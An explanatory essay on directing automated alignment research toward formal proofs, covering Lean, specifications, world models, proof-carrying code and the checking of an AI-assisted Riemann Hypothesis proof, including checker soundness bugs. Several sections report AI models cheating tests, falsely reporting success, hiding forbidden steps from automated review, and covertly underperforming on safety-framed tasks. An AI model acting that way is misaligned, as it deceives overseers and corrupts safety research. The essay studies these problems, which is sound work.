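# Should AI research labour go mainly into formally verified alignment?

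## What a formal proof, a specification and a world model are

Alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and controllable, which means getting them to do what people intend and noticing when they don't. In automated alignment research, AI systems do this work. One proposal is to have them work mostly on formal proofs about how AI systems and the software around them behave, since a program can check such a proof no matter who wrote it. The main ideas behind the proposal come from logic and engineering, and they are the formal proof, the specification and the world model.

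### Why people want AI systems to do alignment research

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work into experiments on AI systems, theoretical work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work to make a particular system better aligned, for instance by improving its training data. Few people do any of this work, and they do it slowly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this becomes dangerous once AI systems speed up the building of more capable AI systems, because if safety work still depends on scarce humans, they will probably run out of time. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same argument that safety research has to keep pace.

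Labour of this kind already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models, to work on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each automated researcher proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise after seeing a score, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The difference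 in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for model usage against the $150 an hour that the humans received.

### Why the results are hard to trust

An AI researcher, like a human one, may simply be mistaken. In most sciences later experiments catch such errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this is less reliable in alignment, because an overoptimistic safety assessment may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. The paper also describes errors that arise only when results are combined. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, and all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far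 too confident, even if every paper is careful.

An AI that does research may also have learned to look right instead of being right. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that survive are the ones the human judges miss. Crude versions of this are easy to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for two models from the spring of 2026. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a harsh setting, so these are not rates for ordinary work. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, so punishing the behaviour is not a dependable cure.

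An AI system may also mislead the people it works for. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their automated researchers and found cheating in 2.4% of them, counting only what the monitoring caught. In some of these runs, the AI concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated review that approves each method. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes a post reporting that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did weaker work, without telling its users, when the instructions framed a coding task as safety research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme, compared with about 16% on otherwise matched tasks framed as capabilities research (research to make AI systems more able). OpenAI's Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy behind the gap, and that the model might just find such tasks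 dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

How much this matters depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and their first example is proving a mathematical result. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy task, on which experts don't reliably agree. Carlsmith is likewise most hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, which include formal proof.

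### A theorem about doubling

A formal proof is written in a logical language so precise that a program can check every step. The person or program that produces the proof is the prover, and the program that accepts or rejects it is the proof checker. Most AI provers today write in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs).

Take the claim that doubling any whole number gives an even number. It needs a definition of "even" first: a number m is even when some whole number k satisfies m = k + k. Six is even because k can be 3. In Lean, with its standard mathematics library, the claim and its proof fit on one line:

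```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

Everything between the name `double_even` and `:=` is the statement that n + n is even for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). Everything after `:=` is the proof. It consists of the number n, which the prover proposes for k, and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself.

At this stage, Lean checks only whether the statement makes sense, not whether it is true. "Even" has to apply to a number, n + n has to be a number, and the whole statement has to be something that can be true or false. The tutorial Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction*, for example, states Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove, in a couple of lines of Lean. It puts `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, where the proof would go.

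To check the proof, the checker substitutes the proposed k, which is n, into the definition of "even" and gets n + n = n + n. The two sides are identical, so the reflexivity rule applies and the checker accepts the proof. If the prover had proposed n + 1, the equation would have been n + n = (n + 1) + (n + 1), and the checker would have rejected the proof because the sides don't match. The checker never has to find k itself. When a Lean user wondered why Lean does not simply compute that 2 is even, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that "you need to input an idea", namely a value of k (Zulip Chat Archive, 2020).

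Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers or text, and have long had programs that catch text where a number should be. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so the part of Lean called the kernel can check a proof mechanically in the same way.

Hardly anyone writes longer proofs out as raw values. People give commands, which Lean users call tactics, and the tactics build the value. To prove that m × n is even whenever n is, the tutorial uses four:

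1. Name the numbers, and name the k for which n = 2 × k.
2. Propose m × k as the number whose double is m × n.
3. Replace n by 2 × k in what remains to prove.
4. Let an algebra routine settle m × (2 × k) = 2 × (m × k).

The kernel checks only the finished value, so a faulty tactic can waste the user's time but cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, Lean's designers isolated a small kernel so that users could have elaborate tools for writing proofs without having to trust those tools.

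### Proof over all cases, tests on some

A computer could also test the doubling claim by doubling the first million numbers. It would quickly find an even result every time, but infinitely many numbers would remain untested. The proof covers them all, because n stands for any number and no step relies on a fact about a particular one. This matters because a claim can pass many tests and still be false. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41 and therefore not prime.

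AI developers face the same limit on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies, which are evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. Such testing can miss serious problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

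Testing can still support an estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. The usual 95% standard would only justify a ceiling of about three failures per million miles. The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars once they were used to them, the test record would be weaker evidence of safety.

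A test does put the real car on a real road, though, while a proof is always about a mathematical description.

### From numbers to programs

A program's text can serve as the description, since it already has an exact meaning. The statement to be proved, in place of "n + n is even", is a specification, a formula stating what the program must do or must never do.

The Lean project's showcase includes zlib, a library for compressing data. A general-purpose AI system converted it from the programming language C into Lean, got the new version through the test suite, and then proved a theorem about it. The theorem states that compressing any data at any compression setting and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original, provided that the original fits within the maximum output size the user has set. This covers every file within that limit, not only those a test suite tries. However,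 the theorem doesn't limit the size of the compressed data, so a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

### A system that acts in the world

The zlib theorem relates a program's inputs to its outputs. When a system acts on its surroundings, people usually care about what happens as a result, so Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and *outcomes*. Proving anything about outcomes requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions.

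For example, a controller for a heated water tank reads the temperature once a minute. Below 75 degrees, it switches the heater on for the next minute. At 75 or above, it switches the heater off. The specification is that the water never gets hotter than 80 degrees. The controller's code alone can't show whether this is true, because it contains no facts about water. So the engineer adds a world model: the water starts at 20 degrees, it warms by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on, it doesn't warm with the heater off, and the thermometer is exact.

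We can now prove that the water never goes above 80. It starts below 80. Suppose it is at 80 or less at some reading. If it is below 75, the heater goes on and the water stays below 78 until the next reading. If it is between 75 and 80, the heater goes off and the water gets no hotter. Either way, it is still at 80 or less a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. This is a proof by induction, and Lean can check it as easily as the doubling theorem.

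The world model here allows any behaviour that fits "at most 3 degrees" rather than predicting the temperature, and the proof has to hold for all of that behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people, whom nobody can predict exactly, in the same way, with a model that permits a set of possible behaviours and a proof that covers every one. Their wider framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, aims at quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. It combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, which supplies the proof or some weaker assurance.

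### Verification, validation and the trusted base

The induction about the tank is an example of verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means judging whether the specification and the world model are the right ones, which can't be done by checking the induction. For the tank, it means judging whether 80 degrees is cool enough for whoever uses the water and whether this heater really adds no more than 3 degrees a minute.

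Engineers made this distinction long before it was applied to AI. At NASA, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment. Tests and inspections count towards both, so formal proof is only one way to verify, though an unusually strict one. In 1984 Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. A similar distinction applies in pure mathematics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means.

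The trusted base of a proved claim is everything that must be right for the claim to hold in reality. For the doubling theorem, it consists of Lean's logic and axioms (the assumptions it starts from), the kernel, the computer that runs the kernel, and the definition of "even". *Trust*, a companion page to the kernel guide, explains that running a proved program adds the compiler, which turns the program's text into instructions for the machine. A claim about the tank also depends on the tank's specification and its world model, which includes the thermometer. Even the doubling theorem's short list can contain a fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that would have let a malicious program get any statement, even a false one, accepted as proved.

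## The argument for having AI systems mainly write proofs

The prover is missing from the trusted base. If the checker is sound, a proof from a liar is worth as much as a proof from a friend, which makes proofs attractive to anyone who has plenty of AI labour and little reason to trust it. Spelled out, the argument for pointing most of that labour at proofs has five premises:

1. AI systems can supply far more research labour than people can, but nobody can yet trust them to do it honestly and well.
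2. Checking a formal proof is cheap, and the verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof.
3. AI systems get better at proving as they get more capable in general, so the method scales with them.
4. People can state the important safety claims as theorems.
5. Other research outputs need human judgement, which does not grow with the supply of AI labour.

Therefore, most AI labour in alignment research should go into proofs.

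The automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 were cheap to run and sometimes cheated, which illustrates the first premise. Several people contributed the other premises over about thirty years, and the earliest of them were not thinking about AI.

### Accepting code from a stranger

An operating system sometimes has to run an outsider's program inside its own core, where the program runs fastest and a mistake can bring down the whole machine. It could watch every step the program takes, but that slows the program down. It could accept only programs with a trusted person's digital signature, but trusted people make mistakes too. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the program should instead arrive with a formal proof that it obeys the rules. They called this proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

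1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example a list of the memory addresses that a program may read.
2. The programmer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The operating system works out, from the program's actual instructions, what must be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. It checks the proof against that statement. If the proof holds, the program can run without supervision.

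Suppose the program may read only bytes 0 to 99 of a message, and one of its instructions reads byte i, where i is a non-negative whole number. The operating system needs a proof that i is below 100 whenever the program reaches that instruction. If the program first checks that i is below 100 and skips the read otherwise, the proof is short because it can cite that check. If an attacker deletes the check in transit, the operating system derives the statement to be proved from the altered program, where nothing limits i to below 100, and the old proof fails.

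The programmer supplies the proof but does not choose what it must show. If programmers could choose, an attacker could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant.

Later work reduced what the operating system had to trust without proof. The logic used in early proofs had rules about data types built in, so a mistake in a rule could have let bad programs through. Appel and Felty (1999) had the programmer prove those rules as lemmas in a general-purpose logic, so the checker would catch such a mistake.

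Proof-carrying code strongly supports the premise that proofs can be checked with little effort and without trusting whoever wrote them. It gives less support to the premise that people can state the important safety claims as theorems, because a policy like "reads only these addresses" is far easier to write down than most of what people want from an AI system.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at tasks from coding to persuasion. They propose that even an AI system whose workings nobody understands could recommend an action if it also supplied a proof that the action is safe. People could check this proof "independent of the alignment status" of the system that wrote it, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical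 falsehood.

This works only if checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the prover can choose among twenty moves at each step. There are 20¹⁰ candidate proofs, about ten trillion, and a prover with no way to identify promising moves might have to try a large share of them. The checker only has to go through the ten steps of the one proof it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, another language for formal proofs, that is only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

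They also note that splitting a proof into parts helps a lot. If the ten-step proof consists of two lemmas of five steps each, there are only 2 × 20⁵ candidates, or 6.4 million. The prover has to come up with the right lemmas first, but they hope language models will be good at this, since people plan proofs in a similar way.

Proving a theorem is a search problem, and AI systems had already mastered other huge searches, such as in chess and Go. Tegmark and Omohundro report that the best AI provers proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. That was good evidence of progress on existing mathematics, though not yet on theorems about large programs or AI systems.

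A funding decision by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs ambitious research, is better evidence that AI systems improve at writing proofs as their general capability grows. David Dalrymple, who was running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI for writing proofs and world models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled the selection of that team because he expected many of the necessary abilities to "come online soon by default". This is still a forecast, but he gave up a central part of his own programme because of it.

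Dalrymple also expects proofs to make good training material. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write code that works only on those tests, while a proof has to cover every case. He claims only that feedback from proofs is much harder to exploit, not that exploiting it is impossible. For example, a model that can choose what to prove can earn the reward by proving something trivial.

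### Which jobs go to AI systems

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. AI systems would do most of this work, but humans would keep control of the specification, with AI help to make sure nothing desirable is missing. AI systems would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

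The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of a language model too messy to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that a prover can verify. Computer chips would run only programs with a valid proof that they meet the required standards.

Dalrymple's plan gives AI systems a larger part in writing the specification and adds a world model. He first sketched it in 2022, under his online name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) developed it into the thesis of the ARIA programme. The aim is a "gatekeeper" that makes sure an AI system, such as one that balances an electricity grid, acts only within agreed limits. One group of AI models helps experts write the world model and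 the specification. Another searches for a proof that the system stays within the limits. A training procedure also adjusts the system to make such a proof easier to find.

Human teams review every change to the world model and the specification, but nobody has to review the search for proofs, because a formally verified checker examines the result. Dalrymple's workflow diagram accordingly limits the modelling systems to roughly human-level ability, while the proof systems may be "potentially strongly superhuman". The reason was already in the 2022 sketch, which noted that clever AI guesses can change how long the verification takes but cannot make its result wrong.

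### How a proof would end the regress

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new AI system is safe and asks an existing one to do the research. It can rely on the findings only if the existing system is aligned. To establish that, the company needs more research, and if an older system does it, the same question comes up about that system. The chain has to end either with human researchers, who are scarce, or with an AI system that the company simply decides to trust.

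A proof can spare the staff from having to trust the system that wrote it. Suppose the existing system has written a filter between the new system and the company's servers, and it claims that the filter never passes on a command that deletes a log file. If it supplies an ordinary report, the staff have to wonder how it tested the filter and whether it left anything out. With a formal proof, they can read the statement being proved and run the checker, and the system's motives no longer matter. In Carlsmith's terms, they can evaluate the output without evaluating the process that produced it.

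People still have to understand what the system has proved. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, has people concentrate on the statement, definitions and assumptions, which together are "a much smaller object" than the proof. For the filter, someone has to check what the definitions count as deleting a log file. If overwriting the file with blanks doesn't count, the logs may still disappear even if the theorem is true.

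The regress returns if people need an AI system to write or explain the statement. davidad considers the objection that people judge formal statements badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He answers that good formal descriptions may turn out to be surprisingly compact, and that Google's programmers manage to review billions of lines of code. He also hopes AI assistants will help, but warns that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untruthful. These answers seem good enough for a short specification like the filter's, but for a mathematical description of a national power grid they are mostly hopes.

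A checker also can't show why a proof is missing. If the AI system reports after a week that it found none, the theorem may be false, it may be too hard, or the system may not have tried. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on coding tasks framed as safety research, whatever the cause. So proofs protect the company from accepting false results but don't guarantee that it gets the results it needs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, accepts a version of this point in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 rewrite of its thesis. She assumes that AI agents can help greatly with formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but adds that how much they help still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are".

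### Why Tegmark and Omohundro want nothing less than proof

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control over AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If the axioms describe a computer, and there is no proof that it never does a certain harmful thing, then it does that thing in at least one situation the axioms allow. Because a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to make it do the harmful thing, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

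Even if a proof of safety exists, engineers may not be able to find it. A device with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the only proof that the device is safe checks every state one by one, the device is safe but nobody will ever be able to prove it. The argument also needs axioms that correctly describe the machine and its surroundings, and critics doubt that anyone can supply these for the physical world.

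The reasoning is more persuasive when there is an intelligent attacker. Testing may show that a flaw appears in only one in a billion random inputs, but that rate is not very reassuring if someone is searching for that input. Even so, Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when they move from "the only path which guarantees" safety to claiming that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. A system without a guarantee might still never cause a catastrophe, just as most unproved software never causes one.

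### A good use of AI labour or the main use

Someone could accept nearly everything so far and still direct only a small part of AI labour to proofs. The weak conclusion is that proofs are a good use of AI labour, and the strong one is that they should be its main use. Both depend on AI labour being plentiful but untrusted and on proofs being easy to check, but they depend on the other three premises in different ways.

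| Premise | What the weak conclusion needs | What the strong conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving ability grows with capability | AI systems can prove some useful theorems | They can prove the theorems that matter most, and soon enough |
| People can state safety claims as theorems | This holds for some useful claims | This holds for most of the important ones |
| Other outputs need human judgement that does not scale | Nothing | This holds for most other research, so that AI labour spent there is worth much less |

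The weak conclusion is already quite secure. The zlib conversion gave users a theorem about a real program, and they can rely on that theorem without trusting the AI that wrote the proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Such projects can be well worth funding even if most alignment research never involves a theorem.

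The premise about human judgement is the weakest part of the case for the strong conclusion. A program could score the automated researchers' training methods, so nobody had to judge each attempt. Scores are easier to game than proofs, but scoring scales. Human judgement also limits the supply of useful proofs, since someone has to read the statements being proved.

Suppose AI systems can produce either a thousand research reports or a thousand theorems a day, and the staff can assess either ten reports or a hundred theorem statements a day. Theorems give the staff ten times as many usable results, and firmer ones, but 900 theorems a day still go unread, so more provers would not help. Work in which one short statement has an enormous proof would help, because a few minutes of reading could then put months of AI labour to use. The filter might be such a case, as might an operating system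 or an encryption library. A study of why a certain training method makes models deceptive is probably not, because its main result is an explanation and much of the work lies in deciding what the experiments mean.

The strong conclusion, that most AI labour should go into proofs, also requires proofs to remain a better use of that labour than experiments as the easy theorems run out. None of the five premises covers this. Even if the first thousand hours do more good in proofs than anywhere else, the next thousand may not, once the systems have proved the theorems that people most wanted.

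### Who holds the strong version

The strong conclusion is hard to find in the works that support the argument's premises. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest. They call efforts to train models towards human preferences valuable but inadequate, and they want every deployed AGI to consist of proof-carrying code. But that rule is about which systems may run, and it leaves open how AI researchers should divide their time. Their list of research problems includes automating mechanistic interpretability (working out how a trained network does what it does), hardware that detects tampering, reliable sensors, and incentives for companies, and much of that work isn't writing proofs.

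In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple complains that very little research effort goes into quantitative safety guarantees. That is a reason to put more effort into them, but not yet a reason to put most of it there. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie contrast his plan with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to leave finding a solution to future AI systems. Dalrymple instead describes a particular kind of system to build, partly with AI labour. Much of that labour goes into the world model, and even after the proof is complete, people examine the system with interpretability tools and try to make it misbehave.

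Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Ammann and colleagues seem to make a stronger claim when they argue that Guaranteed Safe AI is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. They think dangerous systems need a high-assurance guarantee. When nobody can find a proof, their definition also accepts an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, if the estimate becomes exact as computing power grows. A research programme could therefore include a good deal of work other than formal proof and still satisfy them.

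Ammann's rewrite is even more modest. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She also lists an open question on which her programme depends, whether alignment methods will keep working as AI systems become much more capable. That dependence counts against moving most AI labour away from research on those methods.

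*Proofs, Not Prayers*, an essay in favour of formal oversight, is harsher about the alternatives. It calls training bad behaviour out of models "a flawed endeavor", because the same behaviour can be good or bad depending on who asks for it. For example, a bank's engineer may break into the bank's computers to find weaknesses, and a thief who wants help breaking in can claim to be that engineer. This is a serious problem for training models to refuse, but it gives no reason to take AI labour away from experiments that measure what models do, or from building monitors that watch them at work.

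## How a proof from an untrusted AI is checked, and what can go wrong

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was an unusually hard test of the premise that people can accept a proof without trusting its author. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody had read it all, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. According to Mint (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, certified the proof as correct a day later.

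Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as "malicious" in its manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, along with code that tries to trick the user or exploit a bug. The recommended check therefore has several steps, each of which removes the need for one kind of trust.

### From a source file to a verdict

Lean first compiles the file. A large program called the elaborator expands the author's shorthand into complete expressions. In the doubling theorem, the author wrote only `⟨n, rfl⟩`, and the elaborator works out from the statement that the brackets combine a number with a proof that n + n equals n + n. If part of the proof is missing or a step makes no sense, Lean reports an error. A file that compiles may still not prove the theorem, because Lean lets a file modify the elaborator and run its own code during compilation. In *can you hear the shape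 of a lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, warn that a file can even change what the word `theorem` does.

The elaborator outputs a proof object, which the kernel checks inference by inference. If the proof applies a lemma about even numbers, for example, the kernel checks that the proof has shown the number to be even. The elaborator has already made similar checks, but Mario Carneiro, in the Zulip Chat Archive, calls the kernel "a kind of backup plan" because the elaborator is much bigger and more likely to have bugs. Once the kernel has accepted the proof object, nobody has to trust the elaborator either.

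That holds only if the file's own code can't tamper with the kernel, which it might do if both run in the same process. It is safer to compile the file in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), copy the proof object into a plain data file called an export, and run the checker on the export somewhere else. The export contains expressions but no executable code. A malicious file could still produce a misleading export, but this would achieve little, because a sound checker accepts only an export that contains a valid proof.

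The next step is to list the axioms that the proof uses. Suppose that a file contains these two lines:

```
axiom trust_me : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := trust_me
```

The kernel accepts the proof of `solved` because the theorem does follow from the axiom `trust_me`. But `trust_me` appears in the list of axioms the proof depends on, as would any `sorry`. Anyone who checks this list doesn't have to trust the author not to have assumed what was to be proved.

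Finally, someone compares the proved statement with one that the prover did not write. Otherwise the prover could prove something weaker under a famous name, or keep the famous wording and redefine one of the terms. For example, the Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about where a particular function is zero, so a file that redefined the function as one that is never zero would make the hypothesis trivially true. The comparison therefore has to cover every definition the statement relies on. Lean FRO has a tool called comparator that checks whether the exported proof matches the intended statement in a trusted file.

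These tools are recent. In May 2025, Jason Rute proposed in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean should have an official tool to recheck exported proofs and track their axioms, since the existing tools had no official support and might rely on buggy components. In December, also on Zulip, he asked the community to get comparator "battle-tested" before anyone needed it, and to settle how to state famous theorems in Lean so that anyone could check whether a file proved the right one. Less than a year later, a tested comparator and an agreed formal statement were both needed for the Riemann Hypothesis.

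### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function returns zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians care about this because the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.

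Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": is the statement the right one, does the file compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this proof.

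Mathlib already had a one-line version of the statement, so Alpöge did not write one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that version and the definitions behind it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about prime numbers. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with proving a known result.

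Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. In one of them, according to ENTER.CO, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. The match makes it very unlikely that the tested file came from anything but the published code, or that someone altered it on the way.

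The communities used two separate comparison tools to check whether the code proves Mathlib's statement, unwire.hk reports. Both found a match for all five main theorems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The theorems don't cover every kind of L-function for which mathematicians have proposed such a hypothesis. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful check on the definitions.

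The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely, and none of them is about prime numbers.

Several programs then checked the proof itself:

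| Checker | What it is | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official checker, written in C++ | Accepted every file separately; a run on the full export was still going |
| nanoda | A separate checker, written in Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | A checker written in Lean, with a soundness proof | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
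| con-ron | A checker with a soundness proof | Accepted the proof |
| lean4lean | A checker written in Lean, partly copied from the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a computing limit |

Nanoda used 80 threads, so its run would take a single thread at most about 37 hours. Human refereeing is much slower. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014. As Xataka's history of the case shows, writing the formal proof took the most work, and for the Riemann Hypothesis an AI system did most of that work.

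### What the communities certified

In their joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the two projects, endorsed the statement. The communities were certifying a logical fact and did not claim that anyone understands the argument. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said no human understands it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His complaint is a serious one about mathematics as a profession, but the proposal to use untrusted AI labour doesn't need the author to understand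 the proof.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that no completed check had found an error by 22 November, although the official kernel's run on the full export and one end-to-end check had not finished. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. That reflects its rules more than any doubt about the proof, because the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

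### Bugs in the checkers

The strongest reason for caution is that people had fooled Lean's checkers only a few months before. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious file could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't threaten anyone who checked proofs with comparator.

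The bug that Lean's developers fixed six days later was more serious, because it worked even against comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will eventually lead to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in extracts from his account in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and the fake proof exploited both. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

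People who read the Collatz disproof could tell that it was cheating, and so could Claude, but cheating may be much harder to spot in a proof as long as the Riemann one, which has 17 million lines. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, thinks people are good at finding an exploit in a small file, but he calls a small exploit hidden in a huge one "a completely different story". A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would also arouse less suspicion than a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, because it would agree with what most mathematicians already believed, while the disproof contradicts what most of them believe.

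Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. A fault in a basic text-handling function caused the error and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers are not unusually careless. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs (bugs that let a false theorem through) in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

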